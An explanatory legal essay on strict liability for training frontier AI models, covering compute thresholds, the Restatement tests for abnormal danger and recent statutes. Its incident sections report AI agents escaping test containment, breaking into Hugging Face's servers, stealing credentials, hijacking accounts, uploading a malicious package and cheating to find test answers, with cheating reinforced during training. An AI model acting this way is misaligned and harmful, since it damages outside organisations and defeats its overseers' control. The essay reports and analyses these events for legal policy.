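# Strict liability for training frontier AI models above a compute threshold

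## Strict liability, training runs and compute thresholds

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused, even if one took all reasonable care. US law applies it to a short list of hazardous activities, and the standard example is blasting. Some legislators and legal scholars want to add the training of very large AI models to that list, and to identify those models by the amount of computation used to train them.

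A strict liability rule for AI has to specify which acts trigger liability, and this is harder than it is for blasting. An explosive charge that injures people does so at about the moment the crew sets it off. Training an AI model produces a file of numbers on a company's servers. Any injury usually comes months later and through somebody else's act, such as a customer getting the model to help break into a hospital's network. The dangerous act could therefore be the developer's training of the model, its decision (in most cases) to give people access, or a user's harmful use of it. The rule can cover one or more of these acts, and the choice determines who pays and from what moment.

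### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law is the mostly judge-made law under which injured people sue those who hurt them. Its default rule is negligence, which makes defendants liable only if they are shown to have failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) stress that everyone owes this duty of care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is liable in negligence, but a careful driver who hits a cyclist swerving out from behind a van is not, however bad the injury.

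Strict liability removes that defence. Suppose a crew blasting rock for a new road uses the right charge, covers it with mats and clears the area, but a stone still goes through a neighbour's roof. The blasting company has to pay, even if the neighbour cannot show that it made a mistake. The neighbour must still prove that the blast caused the damage, which is easy when the stone is in the attic. Proving causation may be much harder with AI. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that an AI system helped the thief, let alone which one.

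Products liability, the law of defective goods, mixes strict liability and negligence, and how strict it is varies from state to state. It is unclear whether it covers AI models. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Even if software is a product, products liability concerns goods that somebody sells or commercially distributes, so it probably would not cover a model that does damage inside the company that built it or after being stolen.

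### The two tests for abnormal danger

The kind of strict liability that covers blasting applies to "abnormally dangerous" activities (older texts say "ultrahazardous"). These are uncommon activities that remain seriously risky even when people take care. Courts are slow to add activities to this category. When deciding whether a new one qualifies, judges often turn to a Restatement of Torts, a summary of US common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement is not a statute, but courts often follow it. Two editions are relevant here, and their tests differ.

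Section 520 of the Second Restatement, from 1977, gives the judge six factors to weigh:

- whether the activity carries a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings;
- how likely it is that the resulting harm will be great;
- whether reasonable care is unable to eliminate the risk;
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
- whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where the defendant carries it on;
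- how far its dangerous attributes outweigh its value to the community.

One factor will rarely be enough to justify strict liability, but not all six are needed. Driving shows how much the fourth factor, common usage, can matter. Cars kill far more people than blasting does, but nearly everyone drives, and driving has stayed under negligence.

Section 20 of the Third Restatement, published in 2010, reduces the test to two requirements. First, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved, not just the defendant, takes reasonable care. Second, the activity must not be one of common usage. Section 20 no longer lists location and value to the community as separate factors, so a defendant whose activity is dangerous but very useful can cite that usefulness as a separate factor only under the older test.

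### How developers make a frontier model

A "frontier" model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Like any model, it is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, defined by a very large array of numbers called weights or parameters. Programmers write the functions in ordinary software, but no one chooses these numbers by hand, and people largely cannot interpret them.

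The first stage is pretraining. The weights start out more or less random. An algorithm gives the model a fragment of text ("The cat sat on a"), compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this across much of the text on the internet and a growing amount of synthetic data, which is material generated by other models. Pretraining needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which developers generally access through a few large cloud companies. The resulting model can continue a piece of text but do very little else.

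Further training makes the pretrained model useful. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions that human annotators have paired with good answers. Fine-tuning can add a skill or suppress one, such as giving advice on making weapons. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring function rates the attempt, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a second model that imitates human preferences. In a newer variant, which developers began to reveal in early 2025, the score depends on whether the model correctly solves problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. Ramakrishnan credits this variant with most of the recent large gains in those fields. A model may therefore gain much of a skill, such as finding flaws in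 software, after pretraining.

Developers test what models can do and what they tend to do, and may fine-tune a model further if the results are poor. These tests can underestimate a model's abilities. A little extra fine-tuning, or better software around the model, can raise its performance a good deal, and people sometimes discover the most effective ways to draw out its abilities only after release.

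Testing can also cause harm directly. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined researchers prompting a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. Ramakrishnan recounts a similar incident in 2026, in which an OpenAI model got out of a contained testing environment and, without any misuse by a customer, carried out an autonomous hacking operation against another company's online database.

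Companies also use their newest models internally, sometimes well before releasing them to the public. They do this mainly to speed up their own AI research, and they use some models to test and monitor others. Internal use has its own risks because a model with access to a company's systems may behave in ways its developers did not intend.

Developers release models in two main ways. Most frontier developers let ordinary users reach the model through a web page and let other firms' software send it requests. The weights stay with the developer, which can watch for suspicious requests, change the safeguards and cut off a user. The alternative is to post the weights for anyone to download. A person with modest technical skill can then remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and the developer cannot recall the weights. Some arrangements fall in between. Anthropic, for example, gave selected parties,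 including custodians of critical infrastructure, access to a powerful model before offering it more widely. Someone who steals unreleased weights has much the same freedom as someone who downloads posted ones.

### Where training ends

A narrow reading of "training" covers only the final pretraining run. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, says that estimates of training compute typically use this reading, leaving out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning, but that the field has no agreed standard.

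Legislators have tended to define "training" broadly. The EU's AI Act counts the computation used in all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. California's SB 53, as described in Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), counts the computation used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

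For liability purposes, it is hard to defend counting only pretraining as the training run. The activity subject to strict liability would end before the model had acquired many of the abilities that make it useful or dangerous, and a developer could truthfully say that its "training" had produced only a text predictor. It makes more sense to define a training run as all the computation that sets the model's parameters, from initial pretraining through later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Generating synthetic data falls just outside this definition because it doesn't change the parameters.

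The wide reading also has unclear boundaries. During reinforcement learning the model is running and acting, often in software environments, so training and use overlap. Customers can fine-tune a model through the developer's interface or on a downloaded copy, so part of the "training" may be someone else's work. Some improvements involve no training on either reading. Developers can get better results from the same weights by letting a model reason for longer before it answers or by connecting it to tools such as a web browser.

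### FLOP and the laws that count them

Training is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one basic calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP measure the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second measure a chip's speed, roughly as a car's distance travelled differs from its speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26, while a hundred thousand such chips, running at full speed without a pause, would need about twelve days.

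A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a legal rule applies to a training run, a model or its developer. Legislators like the measure because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and because developers can estimate compute in advance and others can verify it afterwards. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using it only as a filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI contained the first such threshold. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but the idea had already spread.

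The EU's AI Act sets the lowest of the main compute thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, work to reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties, as listed in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), require the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The statute also protects whistleblowers.

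New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill its legislature passed also used 10^26. Governor Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's statute, as Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, 2026, adding a requirement new to the United States that developers have an independent third party audit their safety practices. Dunne (2026) writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that the three statutes look deliberately coordinated. All three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

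None of these four laws makes a developer strictly liable for training a model. A developer that crosses the threshold must assess, disclose and report, but an injured person's claim for damages has to rest on other law. This fits the purpose of the American statutes. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it, and public bodies check what they disclose. The California statute's findings mention fault only in referring to developers "taking due care", a term from negligence law.

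California's enacted liability statutes also do not address training. One stops defendants from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. Another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. No enacted US statute appears to impose strict liability for training itself, and no line of court decisions has clearly done so.

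Some bills would change that, but state legislators have recently moved mostly in the other direction. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced the shift partly to the controversy over SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Several later state efforts emphasized transparency more and liability less.

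## What would change if the law named training instead of release

In most lawsuits, nothing would change. Suppose a company trains a model and sells access to it, and a customer uses it to shut down a hospital's network. Whether the law names training or release, the hospital sues the company for the same losses and has to prove that the company did the named activity and that it led to the shutdown. The company did both, and the customer could not have used the model if the company had skipped either.

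The company's best defence would still be that the customer's crime was a superseding cause, a later act that ends the liability of whoever acted earlier. This defence may be slightly stronger against a claim about training, because training is one step further from the injury than release.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude models in an attempt to compromise American government systems (Porcaro, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, 2026). Anthropic had both trained and released Claude, so a law naming either act would have applied to it.

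### When the two rules give different results

The clearest difference concerns harm before release. If a model damages a stranger's computers while its developer is still testing it, a rule about training might apply, depending on its wording, but a rule about release would not, so the stranger would have to prove negligence. A rule about release would never apply to a model that the developer builds only for its own research.

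The two rules also make different firms liable when one firm trains a model and another releases it. If a laboratory trains a model and sells the weights to a software company that offers the model to the public, the laboratory is liable under a training rule and the software company under a release rule, unless the statute counts the sale itself as a release. When a developer posts a model's weights publicly, any cloud company that hosts a copy arguably releases the model too, so a release rule could make small hosts strictly liable for a model they had no part in building.

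Firms can shift some of this cost by contract, with one promising to reimburse the other, so the legal rule matters most when one of them cannot pay. A developer could exploit a training rule by training its models in a subsidiary with few assets and then transferring the weights to the parent company. The victim would have a good claim, but only against a subsidiary that could not pay it. A legislator who chooses training therefore needs to say whether the parent is also liable.

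If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer has not released anything, so a release rule leaves anyone harmed by the stolen model with a negligence claim about the developer's security. A training rule covers the developer in principle, although the developer would argue that the theft was a superseding cause, as owners of stolen explosives have done.

Naming training instead of release can also affect which state's law applies. Many American courts use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. They consider where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it took place, where the parties live or do business, and where any relationship between them is centred. Only the place of the conduct would change, to the data centre or perhaps the office where engineers ran the job. A large run may use data centres in several states. In personal injury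 cases, courts usually start from the law of the place of injury, so the change would often make no difference.

Naming training instead of release would matter more if a state limited its statute to training within its borders. A developer could then avoid a California statute by training in Texas. A statute covering release to people in California would be harder to avoid, because the developer would have to give up its customers there.

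Finally, a training rule makes it easier to act before anyone suffers harm. A training run has a planned start and a known operator, so a legislature could require the operator to prove it has insurance before training begins. Federal law similarly requires nuclear power plant operators to show that they can pay for an accident. The insurer would then have a reason to ask about security during training and testing. If liability began only at release, the developer might not buy insurance until the riskiest tests were over.

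Strict liability for training would not, by itself, let people who fear harm from a training run stop it. Strict liability for blasting, for example, makes the company pay for damage but does not forbid the blasting. Before granting an injunction ordering a company to stop, a court generally wants proof that serious harm is likely and that money could not make up for it. Few outsiders could prove that about a model that does not exist yet. A legislature that wants courts to be able to halt training runs would do better to give an official that power expressly.

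### The Hugging Face breach

These differences matter mainly if models do harm before release. The best-documented case is the escape Ramakrishnan recounts, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents, which could use tools and pursue a task over many steps. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI also tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, with reduced safeguards. It had turned safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on a closed test environment to keep them away from the internet.

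The agents reached the internet on July 8 and began looking for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, between July 11 and 13 they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and obtained passwords and keys for several of its internal systems. They downloaded four private code repositories and some other internal data. They also copied a private 731-megabyte file, connected with a similar test, from a user's account.

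Other organisations were affected less severely. In a July 28 update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) listed four accounts on four other services that the agents had entered using login details exposed on the internet. The agents used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read material in the other two. OpenAI's technical report adds that an agent took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, though Modal said its own platform was secure. The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

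Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity, and on July 20 it connected them to the breach. It told Hugging Face and made its role public on July 21. According to a Reuters investigation summarised in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026), the agent had been free for a week before the company noticed. By OpenAI's own dates, the delay was longer, because it discovered that its agents were behind the breach 12 days after they first accessed the internet and nine days after they first broke into Hugging Face's servers.

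There had been earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Further activity took down an internal service on July 4, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later after making repairs. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response.

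Some of the trouble began during training. On May 13, an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's exposed login token while searching for a file it needed. On May 26, agents in a separate research job used six such tokens to create a repository on the site. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) describes agents hijacking user accounts and probing the site for weaknesses as early as May. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking the May 26 activity to the July breach. The May episodes did far less damage than that breach, but they show that a model can interfere with other people's accounts while the developer is still training it.

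### Other incidents before release

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three incidents. All three happened in tests that outside partners were running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Claude models reached real servers on the internet, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The two companies affected did not know about the access until Anthropic told them. The newspaper calls these incidents escapes, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that the models had not technically broken out, because someone had given them internet access by mistake.

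The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported its own incident in July. According to Porcaro, a model tried to break into the institute's test infrastructure to find answers to an unsolvable problem set.

Developers have also had problems with models that only their own staff were using. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company gave to a limited group of internal users. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access while it added monitoring and further training.

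OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally rise as the models improve. By August, the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

The next incident happened during a training run. On September 20, an agent got around restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed the access to a configuration error. This time OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company judged the incident less serious than the earlier ones,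 and no damage to outsiders was reported, but OpenAI abandoned the run.

On September 25 OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. By October 24 it had resumed training, according to Reuters. The company said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

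### Whether a statute about training would cover these incidents

The main Hugging Face breach did not happen during training, because neither an evaluation nor ordinary use by staff changes a model's parameters. A training statute would still cover the breach if it made whoever trained the model liable for any harm the model later causes, but not if it covered only harm that happens during a training run.

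| Incident (2026) | Stage | Known effect on outsiders | Covered if harm must occur during training? | Covered if the trainer answers for what the model does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 13 | Training run | Use of a Hugging Face user's token | Yes, if it caused a loss | Yes, if it caused a loss |
| OpenAI, July | Evaluation | Breach of Hugging Face; use of accounts elsewhere | No | Yes |
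| Anthropic's three incidents | Evaluation by partners | Unauthorised access to outside systems | No | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Evaluation by a public body | Attempted attack on the institute's systems | No | Yes, if it caused a loss |
| OpenAI's long-task model | Internal use | None reported | No | No loss to compensate |
| OpenAI, September 20 | Training run | Access to a public chatbot | No loss to compensate | No loss to compensate |

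A rule about release would probably cover none of them, though it might cover the tests by outsiders, because a statute could treat giving a model to a tester as a release. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in July, but the agents in the test were running inside OpenAI with safeguards removed, so the sale did not cause the harm.

A statute might also fall between the two versions in the table by covering harm "caused by training". Hugging Face would then have some evidence. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that elaborate forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. Training reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks that may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the July test. OpenAI could reply that the real cause was the test, which combined a capable model with reduced safeguards and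 a flawed enclosure. Both explanations are plausible, so a court might have to hear experts argue over how much of a model's behaviour came from a particular run, and strict liability would lose much of the simplicity that makes it attractive.

Any rule that depends on the stage of development would also be hard to apply in practice. OpenAI used the same research environment for training and evaluation. Agents in separate runs left messages and login details for each other, so work from one run could contribute to harm in another. A victim sees only the intrusion, and the records that show which run it came from belong to the developer.

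Someone harmed by an AI agent may be unable to tell whether it was in training at the time. Condon reports that over the summer, OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions while gathering information on US government websites. In one case they found access keys for Department of Education data, and in another they reposted public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere. No nonpublic information appears to have leaked. If it had, an agency suing under a statute that covered only harm during training would have needed OpenAI's logs to learn whether the statute applied.

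A legislature that wants to cover harm before release should therefore explicitly make the developer liable for what the model does during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* already divides the company's safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment, so developers would recognise the categories. The law could also avoid naming stages. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents.

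The EU's AI Act, which is built around release, excludes research, testing and development done before a provider puts a model on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and lawyers disagree about whether it covers tests like OpenAI's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, noted that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames for the breach.

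The companies have the stronger argument about the prototype, which OpenAI was testing internally and never intended to sell. The Act's phrase refers to deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An accidental escape does not fit that description well, though someone could object that the test stopped being a laboratory exercise once the agents were inside another company's servers. The exclusion less clearly applies to GPT-5.6 Sol because it was already on sale. The dispute concerns regulatory duties and fines, and Hugging Face's right to compensation would depend on other law.

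### Porcaro's argument for covering testing and use

The most direct argument for strict liability since the breach came from Keith Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, on July 29, 2026. He wants the law to treat the testing and use of advanced AI as ultrahazardous, or abnormally dangerous, but he does not propose making training the trigger for liability.

His argument starts from developers' own statements that their models are quickly getting better at breaking into computer systems, partly because developers train them on cybersecurity tasks and partly because the models are improving generally. Developers can add safeguards, but these will be imperfect because the systems are complex, unpredictable and accept almost any input. The models therefore pose some risk to digital infrastructure whatever precautions people take, just as blasting remains risky even when done carefully.

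Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect full damages from either. He sees two main advantages of strict liability over negligence. Judges and juries would not have to work through cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required, and companies that had to pay for accidents would have a stronger incentive to develop better safeguards.

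Porcaro's rule and a broad training rule would both make OpenAI the defendant in the Hugging Face case, since it trained, hosted and tested the models. The rules would differ when a developer posts a model's weights and a criminal downloads them and runs the model on rented computers. Porcaro's rule would then apply to the criminal and perhaps to the cloud company, but apparently not to the developer, which neither hosts nor uses that copy. A training rule would cover the developer and leave the cloud company liable only for negligence. This is probably the strongest practical reason to prefer a training rule to Porcaro's, at least for models whose weights anyone can download.

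Porcaro's main example is also weaker than he suggests. He calls the OpenAI breach a perfect case, but says that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. Such a test, followed by missed warnings, looks more like ordinary negligence than a risk that care could not remove. In a technical report published a month after his article, OpenAI concludes that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, Hugging Face might well win a negligence claim, though it would have to prove what OpenAI should have done differently.

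The September incident fits his argument better, because an agent got past OpenAI's restrictions even though the company had spent part of the summer strengthening its research systems. This is evidence that escapes can continue despite greater care. It is only weak evidence that serious harm will continue too, since OpenAI noticed the escape within minutes and nobody reported a loss.

Porcaro expects someone to try the argument in court soon, perhaps after a data breach or a scam, but he admits it would not be easy to win. Courts have traditionally reserved this kind of strict liability for activities that threaten physical injury or damage to property, but the known losses at Hugging Face were data and access to computers. He thinks judges might extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack also causes physical harm, and that state legislatures could act without waiting for the courts.

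## Would training meet the courts' test for an abnormally dangerous activity?

Under existing law, a court would probably not treat training as abnormally dangerous when the harm came through a user's crime. The outcome is less certain when a model did the damage on its own.

A judge would decide whether training is abnormally dangerous. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that this is a question of law, while juries find facts, such as whether the model caused the injury. If one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third sells it, the judge has to decide which of them did something abnormally dangerous. A company whose step does not qualify is liable only if it was negligent. To hold the trainer strictly liable, a plaintiff therefore has to show that training itself meets the test, not just that the finished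 model is dangerous to use.

### Weil's argument

Weil (2024) makes the main argument that training would meet the test, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The *Oregon Law Review* plans to publish a later version in 2027 under the title *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*.

Under the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when people take reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Weil applies this test to training and deployment together. He thinks the second requirement is easy to meet, because frontier training needs so much compute that it is clearly not in common usage, "at least with current technology". The dispute is therefore about the first. Weil believes it is also met, because reasonable care may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe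 from misuse or from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, but he expects this view to be controversial.

Weil also concedes that courts have never treated a software project as abnormally dangerous. Doing so would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation", he writes, and is not the likely result of "a mechanical application of existing doctrine". A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum took this to mean that even Weil thought the argument "super unlikely" to fit the legal definition. Weil objected that he was predicting only what a judge who simply matches new cases to old ones would do. He argues that judges who come to believe advanced AI might cause human extinction should extend the category, because its rationale applies.

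Judges have extended strict liability to new technology before. In *Berg v. Reaction Motors Division* (1962), New Jersey's Supreme Court imposed it for damage to homes from rocket-engine tests. Five years later, a California appeals court held Lockheed's rocket division strictly liable after ground vibrations from a test firing damaged a neighbour's well. But in both cases the test itself did the damage, and a training run seldom harms anyone so directly.

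A judge could share all of Weil's fears about AI and still think that the dangerous activity is using or releasing a model, rather than training it. Weil understates this legal difficulty in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* when he says that most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt either the catastrophic risk or the politics. He has continued to press for new rules. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 2026), he proposed three changes that would make AI companies answer for what their systems do.

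### Is training in common usage?

Ramakrishnan doubts that frontier models will stay uncommon enough for Weil's argument. He expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more developers, including foreign ones, become able to build them. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that open-source Chinese models would have the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. Under the Third Restatement, common usage rules out strict liability however dangerous the activity is, so a claim that succeeded one year might fail a few years later.

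Training frontier models may stay rare even if using them becomes common. Courts still regard blasting as uncommon, although thousands of mining and construction firms use explosives. Training could spread to dozens of companies and still be much rarer than blasting. A capability can also spread without new training when people download copies of the same weights.

This reply is good but incomplete, because an activity can be in common usage even if very few people carry it on. The Third Restatement's commentary gives the example of a company that sends electricity through wires or gas through mains. A town may have only one such company, but its lines reach most buildings, so the activity counts as common. The rule rests partly on fairness, since people have less cause to complain of a risk when they share in the activity or its benefits than when a few firms profit and strangers bear the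 danger.

Developers would argue that their models reach the public in much the same way. An injured person could cite the Second Restatement's commentary, which treats gas in household pipes as common but a large gas storage tank as uncommon. They could argue that, similarly, using a chatbot is common but training a frontier model is not.

The tank is the better comparison for the training run itself, since few members of the public have any contact with a run. If the court looks instead at who benefits, the developer's argument becomes stronger with each new customer. The cost of compute shows that few firms can train a frontier model, but it settles the question less clearly than Weil suggests, because a judge may also consider how many people are connected to the resulting model.

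### Does a serious risk remain despite care?

Even if the judge accepts that training is uncommon, the injured person must show a highly significant risk. A low probability of harm can be enough if the harm would be enormous, as the Second Restatement's commentary accepts for a nuclear explosion. This helps a claim about AI, because the worst outcomes people fear are very bad and nobody knows how likely they are.

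Some of the evidence would come from the developers' own statements. In November 2026 four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. The groups allege that the developers have no reliable way to control their models. Because the suit concerns unfair competition, the court may never rule on abnormal danger, but people suing for damages could quote the same statements.

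Developers can point out that Amodei's figure covers everything that might go wrong with AI, at every company and for years to come, not the chance that a single training run will injure somebody. To assess runs above a particular compute threshold, a judge would need more specific evidence, such as test results showing what the resulting models can do and how often their safeguards fail.

The Third Restatement's test covers only foreseeable risks, so a plaintiff who stresses how unpredictable AI is may be helping the defendant. Henson (2024) stresses this unpredictability in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, arguing that AI suits strict liability because its harms are almost impossible to foresee, which makes negligence hard to prove. She compares AI with nuclear energy in its early years. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) contrasts AI with dynamite, which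 is highly dangerous but does its damage within predictable limits.

Foreseeability is probably a manageable problem, since it concerns the kind of harm rather than the particular accident. A blasting crew knows that stones may fly but cannot predict which roof one will hit. Developers test whether their models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they could hardly call those dangers unforeseeable. Foreseeability would be harder to show for a kind of harm that nobody had thought to test for.

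### The older test and Henson's argument

Many courts, including California's, have generally used the Second Restatement's six factors. The arguments about four of them are much the same as under the newer test. The other two, whether the activity suits its location and how valuable it is to the community, mostly help developers.

Location matters for blasting, which is far more dangerous in a city than in a desert, but a criminal can misuse an AI model wherever it was trained. A plaintiff could argue that every location is therefore inappropriate, but the location factor would then add nothing to the argument about risk.

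An activity's value to the community can depend on the state. According to the Second Restatement's commentary, courts in Texas and Oklahoma did not regard a properly run rural oil well as abnormally dangerous, while courts in Kansas and Indiana did. California applied strict liability to a well in a crowded part of Los Angeles even though oil was one of the state's important industries. An AI developer in California could point to the jobs and medical research that AI supports, but the oil cases suggest that an industry's value to the state does not always protect it from strict liability.

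The older test has one advantage for injured people, because no single factor decides the case and a judge could still find training abnormally dangerous after it had become common.

Henson is the main scholar to have worked through all six factors for an AI system, but her example is very different from a frontier training run. She considers a widely used tool that analyses patient data to select people for extra medical care, and which favoured White patients over Black ones. She concludes that using it is arguably an abnormally dangerous activity, but she limits this claim to some uses of AI.

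Her argument therefore gives little support to a rule about training, and even less to one with a compute threshold. A tool that ranks patients can do serious harm even if training it took a tiny fraction of the compute used for a frontier model. She also wants courts to drop the common-usage and place factors for AI, which would remove two of the developers' better arguments but would create a new test. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticises scholars who would apply the standard for dynamite to all AI. Henson avoids that criticism by focusing on particular uses, and her approach could support strict liability for hospitals or software vendors whose models are far from the frontier.

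### Makers, sellers and users

The main obstacle to a claim about training comes from cases about guns and chemicals. As Ramakrishnan points out, courts have generally limited this kind of strict liability to people who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to sellers or distributors.

In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's Supreme Court held that making and marketing handguns was not an abnormally dangerous activity. The danger has to be "inherent in the activity itself", and the injuries from guns come later, when somebody misuses them. The Third Restatement takes the same view in a comment on gun sales, which attributes the danger to the guns' "improper use".

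Judge Richard Posner gave the best-known explanation in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). American Cyanamid, a chemical manufacturer, had loaded 20,000 gallons of toxic, flammable acrylonitrile into a rail tank car. The car leaked in a yard near Chicago, and the authorities evacuated nearly 3,000 people. The railroad that ran the yard had to spend almost a million dollars on the clean-up and sued the manufacturer.

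The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable for shipping acrylonitrile, but the federal appeals court reversed. Judge Posner reasoned that the chemical does not eat through a sound tank car. He concluded that the accident happened because somebody had failed to maintain or check the equipment, so negligence law could deal with it. He added that abnormal danger is a property of activities, "not of substances". A manufacturer's activity is not abnormally dangerous merely because its product becomes dangerous after leaving its premises, even if the manufacturer could foresee the danger.

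The year before, the same court had refused to hold Monsanto strictly liable for selling PCBs, toxic chemicals used in electrical equipment, to a company that disposed of them badly. The harm came from how the buyer handled its waste.

When Posner's reasoning is applied to AI, the weights correspond to the chemical. His reasoning covers manufacturing as well as selling, so an injured person cannot avoid it by calling the activity "training". The developer would say that what it made was harmless until a criminal used it.

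Gunmakers take no part in firing the guns they sell, but the developers of most frontier models keep the weights private, run the model for each customer and can refuse requests. A court might well decide that such a developer is a user of the dangerous thing as well as its maker. That would be a reason to impose strict liability for operating the model, but not for training it, and it would not apply when the developer releases the weights and other people run the copies.

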